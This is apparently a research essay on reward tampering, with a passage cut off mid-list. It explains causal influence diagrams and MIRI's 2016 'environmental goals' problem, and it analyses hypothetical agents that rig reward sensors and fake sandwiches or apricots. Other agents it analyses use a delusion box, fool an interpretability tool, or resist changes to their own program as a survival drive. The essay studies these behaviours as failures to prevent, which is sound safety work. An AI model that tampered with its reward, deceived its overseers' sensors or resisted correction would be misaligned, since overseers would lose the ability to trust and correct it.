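# Goals about the world and reward tampering: how an early AI safety problem was restated with causal influence diagrams

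## Background: rewards, tampering and causal influence diagrams

Reward tampering occurs when an AI system trained by reward interferes with the process that computes its reward, and so collects reward without doing its task. In 2016 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, asked how to build a system that pursues an environmental goal, meaning a goal defined by the state of the world and not by what the system's sensors or reward channel report. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) used a graphical tool, the causal influence diagram, to analyse reward tampering. How much of the 2016 question does the later paper answer, and did Everitt and Hutter continue the earlier work or restate the problem independently?

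### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent's surroundings are in some state, the agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. In chess, the state is the position on the board and an action is a move. The reward is 0 until the game ends, then 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. The designer sets the scoring rule, and the agent searches for behaviour that scores well. This search sometimes finds strategies no human had thought of, which makes the method appealing but also makes tampering a worry.

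The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s) that assigns a number to each state. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent seeks the policy that maximises the expected value of R_1 + R_2 + … + R_m, the reward summed over an episode of m steps. Because the agent maximises a sum, it will give up reward now for more later, so an action can be worth taking even if its only effect is to change how later steps are scored.

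The agent often starts out knowing neither T nor R. Everitt and Hutter model this by letting both depend on hidden parameters. Past states and rewards are then evidence about those parameters, so the best policy must depend on the whole history, not just the current state. To simplify most of their analysis, they assume the agent knows T, and they say extending the results to an unknown T is usually straightforward.

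In the partially observed case, the agent never sees the state S_t. It receives an observation O_t that depends on the state, such as a camera image, and has to choose its actions from the history of observations and past actions. The reward function may also lack access to the state. If the program that computes the reward takes a camera image as input, the reward depends on what the image shows, even when that differs from what is in the room.

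When Everitt and Hutter write that an agent has an incentive for X, they mean that X helps optimise the agent's objective. The formalism does not require the agent to want anything.

### Observed, intended and implemented reward

Suppose the designers of a warehouse robot want it to move parcels to a loading bay. A program gives the robot one point for every parcel that a barcode scanner registers there. That program is the implemented reward function, the procedure that turns information about the world into a number. The number the robot receives is the observed reward. The intended reward is the number it would receive if the reward process measured the task the designers had in mind. Typically no machine computes the intended reward, because if one did, the designers would have connected it to the robot.

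In Everitt and Hutter's notation, the observed reward at time t is R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t) and the intended reward is R(S_t; Θ_*). R is a fixed template, and Θ holds its settings, such as the number of points per parcel. If three parcels are in the bay and both Θ_t and Θ_* assign one point per parcel, the observed and intended rewards are both 3. If the robot changes the implemented settings Θ_t to assign 100 points per parcel, the observed reward rises to 300, while the intended reward is still 3.

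The implemented settings carry a time index because they can change from step to step, depending on the current settings, the intended ones, the state and the agent's action. So one probability distribution covers both the supervisor who corrects a mistake in the price list and the robot that rewrites it. To tell these apart, Everitt and Hutter add a set of conditions under which the designers mean the function to operate. In their running example, a toy gridworld of rocks and diamonds, the conditions are that the agent does not dodge the user who would correct it and does not step on the tiles that hold the settings.

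An agent can also earn reward without doing the task when nobody has touched the reward function. Suppose the robot carries one parcel back and forth past the scanner and collects a point each time. The program runs as written, but its programmers specified the wrong reward. Everitt and Hutter call this reward gaming and reserve "reward tampering" for improper influence on the reward process itself. They describe tampering as changing the objective to match reality, whereas an agent ordinarily changes reality to match its objective. Some writers use "reward hacking" for both gaming and tampering.

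In reward function tampering, the agent changes the implemented reward function, its output or the way it is updated. In one form of this, feedback tampering, the agent influences the human feedback that trains the function. In input tampering, the agent falsifies the information that the function receives, as when the robot holds a sheet of printed barcodes up to the scanner. The line between input tampering and gaming is not perfectly sharp, because the program is still intact, so Everitt and Hutter's revised 2021 text describes input tampering as a special kind of gaming.

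An older word for much of this is "wireheading", which goes back to experiments of the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an implanted electrode. AI researchers borrowed it for agents that take control of their reward signal. They sometimes use it for any reward tampering and sometimes only for the crudest kind, where the agent writes the largest possible number into its own reward channel. Everitt and Hutter list it among their keywords but rely on the narrower terms.

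### Reading a causal influence diagram

Influence diagrams predate the problem of reward tampering. Decision analysts were drawing them in the 1980s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl later gave arrows between variables an exact causal meaning. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Daphne Koller and Brian Milch with first combining Pearl's account of causation with game theory, and lists reward tampering among the AI safety problems that researchers have modelled using tools developed from that work.

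A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each node stands for a variable. Square nodes are decisions, diamond-shaped nodes are utilities, and round nodes are chance events, which cover everything else. The agent maximises the sum of the utilities, which in reinforcement learning are the rewards. A solid arrow from X to Y means that X may causally influence Y. Arrows into a decision are dotted and are called information links. They show what the agent knows when it decides, and the policy can depend only on this information.

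A reinforcement learning problem becomes a diagram in a few strokes. The first action A_1 and the first state S_1 both have arrows to the second state S_2, and S_2 has an arrow to the second reward R_2. To let the reward function change over time, add a node for the implemented settings at each step, with an arrow from Θ_2 to R_2 and another from A_1 to Θ_2. There are now two short routes from the first action to the second reward:

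A_1 → S_2 → R_2

A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2

On the upper path the robot earns its points by moving parcels, and on the lower path it edits the price list. For every tampering problem, Everitt and Hutter look for the path that corresponds to the tampering, then describe each proposed solution as a change to the diagram that removes that path.

When a modeller leaves out an arrow between two variables in a causal influence diagram, they assume that neither directly influences the other. A drawn arrow only permits direct influence, which can have any strength, including none. For this reason, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the graph, which gives only the structure, from the model, which adds the probabilities, so many models can share the same graph.

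A diagram may describe the world as it is or the world as the agent represents it. Most of Everitt and Hutter's diagrams do both, assuming that a capable agent has grasped the general structure of its environment. But an agent's representation can differ from the world, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a case from the philosophy of intention. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The path from Louis's driving, through the pedestrian, to his uncle's death appears in a diagram of the facts but not in a diagram of Louis's beliefs, which is the one to use for working out what he intended.

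### Two rules about paths

An instrumental goal is an effect that the agent can cause and that raises its reward. The first rule for finding one in a diagram is that influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path, which follows the arrows forward, from one of the agent's decisions to one of its utilities. The agent can't affect X unless a directed path leads from a decision to X, and it gains nothing by affecting X unless one also leads from X to a utility.

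Early versions of the analysis used only the second of these conditions. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues said that an agent has an "intervention incentive" on X if being able to set X however it likes, in addition to choosing its policy, would raise its best expected utility. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that this definition includes events the agent could never bring about. A chess program, for example, always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation. Their own example is a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and cares about the students' test results. The lecturer can use the decision to control attendance, which affects the results. Student illness also affects the results, but the decision cannot alter it. The reviews of the lecturer's latest paper neither depend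 on the decision nor affect the results.

The broader notion is still useful because, as the 2019 paper points out, models are approximations. If the agent would gain from controlling X but the diagram contains no way for it to do so, X is still worth guarding in case the diagram is wrong. The paper's example is the video game Super Mario, where somebody found a sequence of button presses that makes the game environment run arbitrary code. A designer drawing a diagram of that environment would probably not have included an arrow from the buttons to the program.

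Under the second rule, if every path from X to a utility runs through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence X is to gain information. X can then affect reward only by changing what the agent knows and therefore does, so the agent benefits from X being more informative.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues explain this with a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat in order to become fitter. The right amount depends on the person's physical activity, which the system cannot observe; it sees a step count from a fitness tracker. Physical activity also bears on fitness directly, so influence over it would be valuable for its own sake. The tracker's firmware is different. It reaches fitness only by way of the step count and the system's own recommendation, so the sole use of better firmware is a more accurate count. The example also has a third kind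 of node, an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count alone. Anyone who has the count learns nothing from the estimate, so it is safe to delete the information link from the estimate to the decision, and after that the system has no reason to influence the estimate at all. (There is a mechanical test for such useless links, called d-separation, which checks whether a variable can still carry information about another once certain others are known.)

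Adding one arrow to the diagram can stop the second rule from applying. Suppose the warehouse robot keeps a log of blocked aisles and consults it before choosing a route. As long as nothing else reads the log, the robot gains only by keeping it accurate. If the reward program starts to read the log too, a path runs from the log to the reward without passing through any of the robot's decisions, and the robot may gain by falsifying the log. The same is true if a human supervisor reads the log and awards the points, because only the agent's own decisions count for this rule.

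### The instrumental control incentive

The first rule does not specify exactly what "gaining by influencing X" means. Testing whether the agent does better with full control of X only brings back the intervention incentive and the problem of the resigning chess opponent. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) introduced the instrumental control incentive to settle this. Carey and colleagues had set out the idea a year earlier under the name "control incentive".

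The definition needs a little machinery. In a structural causal influence model, every variable other than the decision is a fixed function of its parents in the graph and a private random term. All the luck is in the random terms, so one can hold the luck constant and ask what would have happened under a different decision. Write X_d for the value X would have taken had the decision been d. Write U_{X_d} for the total utility that would have resulted if X had taken that value while the decision itself, and every effect of it that bypasses X, stayed as it was. Let c be a decision context, that is, a possible set of observations at the moment of deciding. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some context c of positive probability and some alternative decision d satisfy

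E[U_{X_d} | c] ≠ E[U | c].

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the same idea without symbols in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. They imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only via X and one that acts in every other way. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if the first copy makes a difference to the agent's utility.

The phrase "every optimal policy" matters when there is more than one optimal policy. For example, the robot might be able to reach the maximum score either by editing its price list or by moving parcels, with editing adding nothing once the parcels are in place. Moving parcels is then an optimal policy that gets no benefit from the price list, so by this definition there is no incentive on the list, even though another optimal policy edits it.

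The 2021 paper proved a criterion that one can check by eye. A diagram with a single decision D admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from D to a utility node that passes through X (or ends there, in the trivial case where X is itself a utility). "Admits" means that at least one choice of functions and probabilities produces the incentive. Without such a path, either D does not affect X, so that X_d is just X, or X does not affect utility. In both cases the two expectations are equal whatever the functions and probabilities. If the path does exist, we can produce an incentive by letting every node along it copy the node before it, with D free to be 0 or 1 and every other utility held constant. The best decision is then D = 1, which yields a utility of 1 at the end of the path. If X instead took the value it would have under D = 0, that utility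 would be 0, so there is an incentive to control X. The criterion is therefore sound and complete, meaning that it identifies every node for which an incentive is possible and no others.

A three-node example shows how much this settles. The robot makes one decision, whether to edit its price list, Θ. The decision has an arrow to Θ, and Θ has an arrow to the reward. The original list gives a reward of 1. An attempt to edit the list succeeds eight times in ten and otherwise leaves the original in place. Only the reward from the edited list remains to be chosen.

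| The edited list pays | Best decision | Expected reward | Expected reward had Θ followed the other decision | Incentive on Θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | edit | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 | 1 | yes, to change it |
| 1 | either | 1 | 1 | none |
| 0 | leave | 1 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | yes, to keep it |

All three rows have the same graph. In the first, the robot gains 7.2 points on average by tampering. In the second, it has no reason to tamper, although the path from decision to reward still runs through the price list. Everitt and Hutter mention a similar case: an agent whose implemented reward function already gives the maximum to every state has no instrumental goal to tamper with it. People tend to overlook the third row. The criterion covers influence in either direction, and protecting the reward function from change is also a way of controlling it. Deleting the arrow from the decision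 to Θ makes the list independent of the robot's decision, so the third and fourth columns agree in every row, whatever the payoffs.

Ward and colleagues later found that the same path criterion applies to a formal definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if it would find some other action just as good, were that action also guaranteed to cause the outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage standing if the money had been coming anyway. Guaranteeing the car's destruction would not have changed his choice, so he didn't intend to destroy it, and in the graph the car is on no path to his utility. Intention concerns particular outcomes of a particular action, whereas the instrumental control incentive concerns a variable and has to hold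 under every optimal policy. The fact that these different definitions share the path criterion is some reason to think it captures what people mean by an instrumental goal.

### What a diagram cannot show

If the diagram is right, a missing path means the incentive is absent, but a path shows only that the incentive may be present, and one needs the numbers to find out. Everitt and Hutter accordingly write that a standard agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper. The graph also does not distinguish a gain of 7.2 points from a gain of a millionth of a point. In their account of incentives from a causal perspective, Everitt and colleagues leave quantifying an agent's degree of influence to future work.

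The theorem also covers only a single decision, while Everitt and Hutter's diagrams usually have several. *Incentives from a causal perspective* suggests two ways to apply it to them: assume that all decisions but one follow fixed policies, or treat the agent's whole policy as a single decision. The first assumption is often unrealistic because policies adapt. The second approach works only with a single agent and doesn't show which step an incentive belongs to. For one agent with one fixed objective, that loss of detail is tolerable, because the agent still can't gain by influencing X if none of its decisions leads to X or if X leads to no reward.

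When several parts of a system adapt, the lack of a path from a variable to the agent's utility does not always mean that the agent has no incentive to control that variable. Some reinforcement learning systems consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and the diagram has no path from the state of the world to that score. The actor still behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because the critic has learned to predict the reward that follows from each state. Everitt and colleagues therefore restrict the single-decision criterion to cases where no other mechanism adapts to the change under study.

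An agent does not necessarily act on its incentives. Everitt and Hutter argue that incentives are a guide to what agents do in the limit of increasing capability, but grant that the training algorithm, data and random seeds also shape what an actual agent does.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) classes the approach as descriptive, in that it identifies what an agent has an incentive to do from a given causal graph. The modeller must supply that graph and label its nodes, and the labels affect the answer. In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues discuss a neural network whose human overseers use a tool to interpret its internals. If the modeller labels the internals as the decision, the diagram has an instrumental control incentive on the interpretation, which suggests an incentive to fool the tool. They choose the internals over the network's outward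 behaviour, which might seem more natural, by asking what retraining would change. Different feedback would produce different internals but would not change how behaviour follows from them, so they treat the internals as the decision.

The label "reward function" depends even more on the modeller. In the warehouse robot example, the modeller can merge the price list into the state, which then includes the parcels, the bay and the contents of the computer's memory. The two routes from action to reward become one, A_1 → S_2 → R_2, and editing the list becomes another way to reach a high-reward state. The robot's options, rewards and best policy are unchanged, but the description no longer shows any tampering because no node is called the reward function. Everitt and Hutter accept that in a standard Markov decision process there is no fact about whether the agent has tampered with its reward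 function until someone decides which part of the environment to read as that function and under what conditions it is meant to operate.

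## The 2016 problem: goals about the world, not about sensor readings

Everitt and Hutter (2019) begin with a reward function and look for ways an agent could corrupt it, while Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at MIRI (2016) began one step earlier, with the task. Their paper, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, proposed eight research topics for making future machine learning systems safe, the fourth of which was "generalizable environmental goals". Machine learning usually defines goals in terms of the data a system receives, and reward is part of that data, just as camera pixels are. Taylor and colleagues thought that all reward hacking, where a system takes over the mechanism that dispenses its reward, could be seen as a failure to specify suitable environmental goals.

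### A sandwich and three sensors

Their example is a system that has to make sure a certain person gets lunch. The designers might put various objects on a scale in front of a camera, feed the scale and camera readings to the system, and have people label the readings from food as good and the others as bad. Or they might have a person in the room press a reward button whenever there is food in the room.

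Now suppose the system can make an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one from where the camera and the person are. Because the designers used ordinary food and ordinary objects in training, two goals fit every example: "there is food in the room" and "the camera, the scale and the person all register food". The goals differ only when something fools all three sensors at once, so training on more real sandwiches wouldn't distinguish them. The designers could add some fakes and label them bad, but only fakes that somebody recognised. The system could then learn the goal "a person would label this as food", which an undetected replica still satisfies.

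Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the agenda's authors, argued that the data do worse than leave the question open. He did so on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, one person puts objects on a pedestal in front of a webcam, and another presses a button on seeing what looks like a strawberry. The button press comes at the end of a causal chain:

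strawberry → strawberry on the pedestal → observer sees it → observer judges it to be a strawberry → button

The designers mean to point at the strawberry, but concepts further along the chain predict the labels better. If the observer slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, a model that includes the observer's hand and the banana peel can explain the label, but no fact about strawberries can. Suppose 990 of 1,000 labels are right and the other ten come from slips and convincing plastic fruit. The concept "strawberry" predicts 990 of the labels, while "whatever makes the button go down" predicts all 1,000.

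A learner that understands little about people can't form the concept that scores better, so it learns the concept of strawberries and seems well trained. A more capable learner would find the better-scoring concept from the same data. The problem might therefore appear only once the system understands people well enough, possibly long after testing.

Experiments don't resolve the ambiguity either. A system that is uncertain which concept its designers meant could put a plastic strawberry on the pedestal and see whether the observer presses the button. If the observer does, the result supports the wrong concept, because the experiment has interfered with the channel that was supposed to carry the answer. It might work better to have the system describe the alternatives and ask in words. Yudkowsky also considered forbidding the learner from using the observer to explain the labels, but worried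 that even then the "strawberry" concept could become so complicated that it contained an implicit model of the observer's psychology. He still thought the problem might be manageable, for instance by capping the concept's complexity once the system had learned it well enough.

Taylor and colleagues thought that adding sensors, an obvious remedy for the fake sandwich, was unlikely to scale to highly capable systems. Such a system could make the replica look right to a second camera behind it, and could deceive a second observer too. Their general standard was to reject any long-term solution that depends on a system not knowing a discoverable fact or not thinking of a strategy. They wanted a system that would give a low rating to fooling every sensor at once, "even if it could find such a policy".

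This argument is a prediction, and they offered no proof that sensors must fall behind. The people doing the checking may also have better tools by then. But if sensors define the goal, the designers have to stay ahead of the system indefinitely, and I don't think anyone would choose that if they could give the system a goal about the sandwich itself.

### The delusion box

The agenda's worst case comes from *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), in which Ring and Orseau asked what several kinds of ideal agent would do if they could rewrite their own inputs. They modelled these agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and gives more weight to the simpler ones. No computer could run such an agent, but it shows what an objective would lead an agent to do if its ability were not a limit.

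Ring and Orseau split the world into an inner environment and a delusion box, a device that every observation passes through on its way to the agent. Each action consists of an ordinary action in the inner environment and a program d for the box. If the inner environment produces the observation o, the agent receives d(o). At the start, d leaves observations unchanged. They then compared four agents that differ in what they maximise.

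| Agent | What it maximises | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Reward, which is part of the observation | Sets the reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined on its observations, as soon as possible | Produces the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a predictable sequence |
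| Knowledge-seeking | Information about its environment | Does not use it consistently |

For the reinforcement learning agent the argument is short. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to having a delusion box, and r̄ the reward it expects without using one. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that the agent would get full reward in any world that has no box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

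P > 1/(2 − r̄).

With r̄ = 0.5 the threshold is two-thirds, and with r̄ = 0.9 it is about 0.91. An agent that already gets a lot of reward has less to gain, so it needs to be surer that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be that sure.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal to seize, but it can still prefer the box. Its utility halves with each step of delay. Suppose the shortest run of observations that counts as success takes three steps, and achieving the goal without the box takes six. Using the box is then worth at least P × 2⁻³, compared with 2⁻⁶ for achieving the goal without it, so the agent uses the box if P is above one-eighth. Replacing the reward with a goal doesn't prevent this, because the goal is still a function of what the agent observes.

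The knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the box alone, since it learns nothing about the inner environment by looking at the output of its own program. Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent may be the best suited to serve as an artificial general intelligence. However, it avoids delusion because its one fixed goal is information, and that goal doesn't include other things people might want from it, such as preparing a meal.

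In the second half of the paper, they also let the environment alter the agent's code. A reinforcement learning agent with a delusion box already has the maximum reward and can lose it only if something changes its program. They argued that, under some simplifying conditions, the optimal agent then behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive. So a system that has fooled its sensors may not be harmless, because it still has a reason to prevent changes to its program.

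### Agents that learn a utility function

If a goal defined on observations invites delusion, one could treat observations as evidence about the goal. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent along these lines. At step k it chooses the action a that maximises

Σ_h P₁(h | h_<k, a) · Σ_U P₂(U | h) · U(h).

Here h is a complete history of actions and observations, h_<k is the part that has already happened, and U ranges over candidate utility functions. P₁ predicts which histories will follow from the action. P₂ gives the probability that each candidate is the right one, given a history. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether a person wants soup or a sandwich, and the person asks for soup. If P₂ now assigns 0.9 to "soup is worth 1 and a sandwich 0" and 0.1 to the reverse, a history that ends with soup scores 0.9 and one that ends with a sandwich scores 0.1.

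However, the agent's actions help determine h, and h determines P₂. If sandwiches are easier to make, the agent might benefit from getting the person to ask for one. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when some kinds of agent face this problem and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

Taylor and colleagues took Dewey's agent, together with Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to define utility on the agent's internal model, as a good general framework. They said it requires a programmer to specify three things:

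1. the type of the world-state, that is, what kind of object a description of the world is;
2. a prior over utility functions, which map world-states to numbers;
3. a value-learning model, which relates utility functions and state transitions to observations.

They wrote that it is straightforward to define the ideal agent given all three, but they thought formalizing the three would take significant research.

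### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter (2016) advanced the value-learning model in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent takes one action a, which leads to a state s. A human or a program evaluates the state with the true utility function u* and sends the intended reward, u*(s). The agent receives d_s(u*(s)), where d_s is a delusion function that depends on the state. If the agent has rigged its sensor to read 1, d_s maps every reward to 1.

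The agent has two sets of beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r in state s, taking into account that the sensor may be rigged. C(u) is its prior over utility functions, which implies a second prediction about reward, C(r | s), the total prior probability of the utility functions that give state s the value r. When the sensor isn't rigged, the two predictions should match, and Everitt and Hutter assume that they do. A rigged sensor usually makes them differ. For example, the agent can be certain of observing a reward of 1 even though its prior gives little probability to utility functions that value the state at 1.

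They turn this mismatch into a constraint by letting the agent choose only consistency-preserving actions. An action is consistency-preserving if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. The designer can check this by querying the agent's probabilities, without listing the ways of rigging a sensor or finding the place in a neural network that represents whether the sensor has been rigged.

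The chess example shows how much the constraint matters. The agent can reach a neutral position or lose. Losing is worth −1 under the true utility function, u₁, and +1 under u₂, while the neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent's prior is C(u₁) = 2/3 and C(u₂) = 1/3, so it already considers the true utility function more likely.

| Outcome and sensor | Expected utility after seeing the reward | Consistency-preserving? |
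|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | Yes |
| Loss, honest sensor | 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3 | Yes |
| Loss, sensor stuck at 1 | 1 | No: B(1 given loss) = 1, C(1 given loss) = 1/3 |

Without the constraint, the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1. A reward of 1 after a loss is possible only under u₂, so the agent becomes certain that its goal was to lose and values the loss at 1. Treating reward as evidence therefore doesn't prevent tampering in this example. Everitt and Hutter prove more generally that the unconstrained agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learner would, because the average of u(s) over its updated beliefs equals r.

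With the constraint in place, the probability of a reward cancels against the same term in Bayes' rule:

Σ_r B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = C(u).

On average, then, no permitted action shifts the agent's beliefs about its goal in either direction. Everitt and Hutter adapted this condition from Armstrong, and compare it to looking in a fridge. Seeing milk should inform you that there is milk, but deciding to look should not. The value of an action reduces to

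V(a) = Σ_s B(s | a) · Σ_u C(u) · u(s),

and the observed reward has dropped out. The agent ranks its actions by the states they lead to, so it prefers the neutral position to the loss.

They also tried it in a toy model with 20 states, made by combining five situations with four sensor conditions: honest, inverted, stuck at the lowest reward and stuck at the highest. A reinforcement learner always chose a state with the sensor stuck at the highest reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with honest sensors. But to work out its prior over ten utility functions, it needed two states that the designers guaranteed to be free of delusion.

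The theorem removes the incentive to rig the sensor, but it doesn't rule out rigged sensors. In the neutral position, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test because a working one would also read 0. Everitt and Hutter assume that delusion happens only when an agent deliberately causes it, so an agent with no incentive will stay undeluded. Their evaluator also sees the true state and makes no mistakes, so a replica good enough to fool the person with the button has to count as part of the delusion function. They left the extension to many steps for later work and had no robust way to specify a prior that meets the consistency assumption. Taylor and colleagues credited them with easing the third item on the list but considered the world-state and the prior still open.

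### Measuring the distance to a real sandwich

Taylor and colleagues then sketched a way to define the utility function. They suppose that the system has already learned a model of the world in which each state S is a very high-dimensional object. A person puts a sandwich in the room while the system observes, and the designers read off the state, called G, that the model now assigns to the world. G certainly contains a sandwich, so the aim is to make the world resemble G.

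Resemblance in every respect would be the wrong target, because G also includes the time of day and where the person was standing. They therefore look for a function φ that compresses each state into a short list of n numbers, its features, and define

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖².

The double bars denote ordinary distance. Utility is 0 when a state has the same features as G and falls as its features get further from G's. How well this works depends on φ, and Taylor and colleagues test the idea on three states. In state A, the system has just put a sandwich in the room. In state B, it has put a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and has tricked the person into pressing the button. In state C, it has unplugged the camera and scale and connected itself to a delusion box, a virtual reality it made itself.

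A and B produce the same observations now, so features that only summarise current readings can't distinguish them. But they lead to different observations later. If the system moves the camera, the sandwich in A still looks like a sandwich, while the one in B turns out to be flat. Taylor and colleagues propose choosing φ so that a simple function of φ(S) predicts the observations that would follow from each possible course of action. Such a φ has to encode the difference between A and B.

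In an invented example, φ has two features: how much the camera's view resembles a sandwich now, and how much it would resemble one after the camera moved.

| State | φ | U |
|---|---|---|
| G, the reference sandwich | (1, 1) | 0 |
| A, a new sandwich | (1, 0.9) | −0.01 |
| B, picture and rock | (1, 0) | −1 |
| C, delusion box | (1, 0.9) | −0.01 |

The method fails on state C because the system can program the box to respond to every action exactly as the real room in state A would. When the system "moves the camera", the box shows a sandwich from the side. Since C and A lead to the same observations whatever the system does next, features chosen for their predictive value need not distinguish them. The system could even program the box to imitate G and score a perfect 0, which is better than it would score by making a real sandwich. Taylor and colleagues admit that nobody would expect a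 system to build a virtual world just to avoid making a sandwich, but think it more likely if the task is very difficult.

Their suggested repair is to consider how the system got there. Let C_{t−1} be the state just before the system enters the box. At that point it can still turn back, look at the table and see no sandwich, so C_{t−1} predicts different observations from A and its features should be far from A's. By the triangle inequality,

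‖φ(C_{t−1}) − φ(C)‖ ≥ ‖φ(C_{t−1}) − φ(A)‖ − ‖φ(C) − φ(A)‖.

If φ(C) were close to φ(A), the last term would be small, and the features would have to change sharply as the system entered the box. The designers can try to prevent such jumps by requiring φ to be "slow", meaning that its values change little between steps. Then φ(C) has to stay near φ(C_{t−1}) and away from φ(A), so the real sandwich gets the higher utility. Slow features had already proved useful in reinforcement learning for other reasons.

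I see two difficulties with this that the agenda does not discuss. First, a real sandwich can also arrive suddenly. There was no sandwich on the table a moment before state A, so a φ that can't jump may fail to register the sandwich when someone puts it down. The designers need features that jump for real sandwiches but not for simulated ones, which is close to the distinction they wanted φ to supply. Second, a system that replaced its camera feed a few pixels at a time might never cause a large jump.

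Because φ is a function of the state in the system's own model, it can only distinguish situations that the model represents as different states. A model trained to predict observations may represent A and C as the same state, and then φ(A) = φ(C) whatever φ the designers choose. Before designers can refer to the sandwich, the model has to contain something that corresponds to it, and they have to find it there. This problem is called ontology identification. Taylor and colleagues presented the whole proposal as worth exploring and wrote that it needed more work to formalise and study.

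### An apricot on a plate

Arbital's *Environmental goals* presents the same problem in a form closer to an experiment. The page is undated, but a short companion piece, *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (Yudkowsky, 2016), is from 14 April 2016. It poses the problem of finding an algorithm that pursues a goal about the causes of its sense data, even though it could spoof its own senses.

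The task in *Environmental goals* is to put an apricot on a plate, and an observer who sees one there presses a reward button. A capable system might instead make cheap fake apricots, take control of the button, change how a button press registers as an input, or seize the input channel directly. Yudkowsky treats these as one problem, in which the designers intended only one effective way to obtain the reward, but a more capable system has others.

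In the toy version, hidden variables E₁, …, E_n describe the environment, and E₁ is 1 when there is an apricot on the plate. The agent takes actions A and receives a complex input S, which stands for the video, and a reward R. At first, the designers restrict the agent's actions to a narrow range, for instance by clipping each number it outputs to between 0 and 0.5. Within that range it can affect only E₁ to E_m. The remaining variables stay at zero, and as long as they do, R = E₁. Once the designers lift the restriction, some settings of the remaining variables produce reward more easily, with no apricot on the plate.

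Suppose the agent gets an apricot onto the plate in three attempts out of ten, and a newly available action holds the button down in nine out of ten. An agent trained in the standard way would probably produce apricots during the first phase and switch to the button once the new action became available. A causal influence diagram would show one path from action to reward through E₁ and another through the button. The second path would be closed during training only because the agent's actions couldn't yet affect the button.

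A solution has to keep raising E₁ after the restriction is lifted, and use the wider range of actions to do so more effectively. Freezing the agent's behaviour at the end of training would prevent tampering but fail this condition. The agent must also be able to interfere with S, for example by putting a screen in front of the camera. Otherwise it might learn to pursue some feature of the video that always happens to match E₁, and would appear to have solved the problem only because it had no way to interfere with S.

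Yudkowsky outlined two approaches. One is to identify the latent cause. To make initial progress, he was willing to assume that the environment is structured as a Bayesian network, a known kind of causal model. An algorithm would single out E₁ while the agent is passive, and the agent would keep optimising E₁ once it could interfere with signals.

The other is to train the agent to avoid tampering. The designers repeatedly widen its range of action, each time opening up a new and easier way to get reward without an apricot. At first, the agent gets an additional signal, Q, whenever it has obtained reward by a fake route. Later, the designers switch Q off and widen the range further, hoping the agent has learned a general rule against such routes. Q can't be a permanent safeguard, because the agent must eventually be able to interfere with Q too.

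In a closing remark on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky judged the tampering approach much closer to something people could try with the software of the time, but ad hoc. He asked what would happen if somebody else began to interfere with the reward button. An agent whose goal is to produce apricots should keep producing them, but an agent that has only learned not to tamper has no obvious reason to, since the interference isn't its own. By this test, an agent can lack both an incentive to tamper with its reward and an environmental goal.

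### Four demands on a solution

From the agenda and the Arbital pages one can extract four demands by which to measure later work.

1. **The agent gains nothing by fooling its sensors.** It must rate the picture and the rock, and the delusion box too, below a real sandwich, even when it is able to bring them about.
2. **The agent learns the right goal from ambiguous labels.** The training data fit "sandwich" and "whatever makes the person press the button" alike, and may fit the button better. The method has to arrive at the sandwich anyway.
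3. **The agent has a usable representation of the world.** Its model must distinguish a room with a sandwich from a perfect simulation of one, and the designers must be able to find the sandwich in the model and attach the goal to it.
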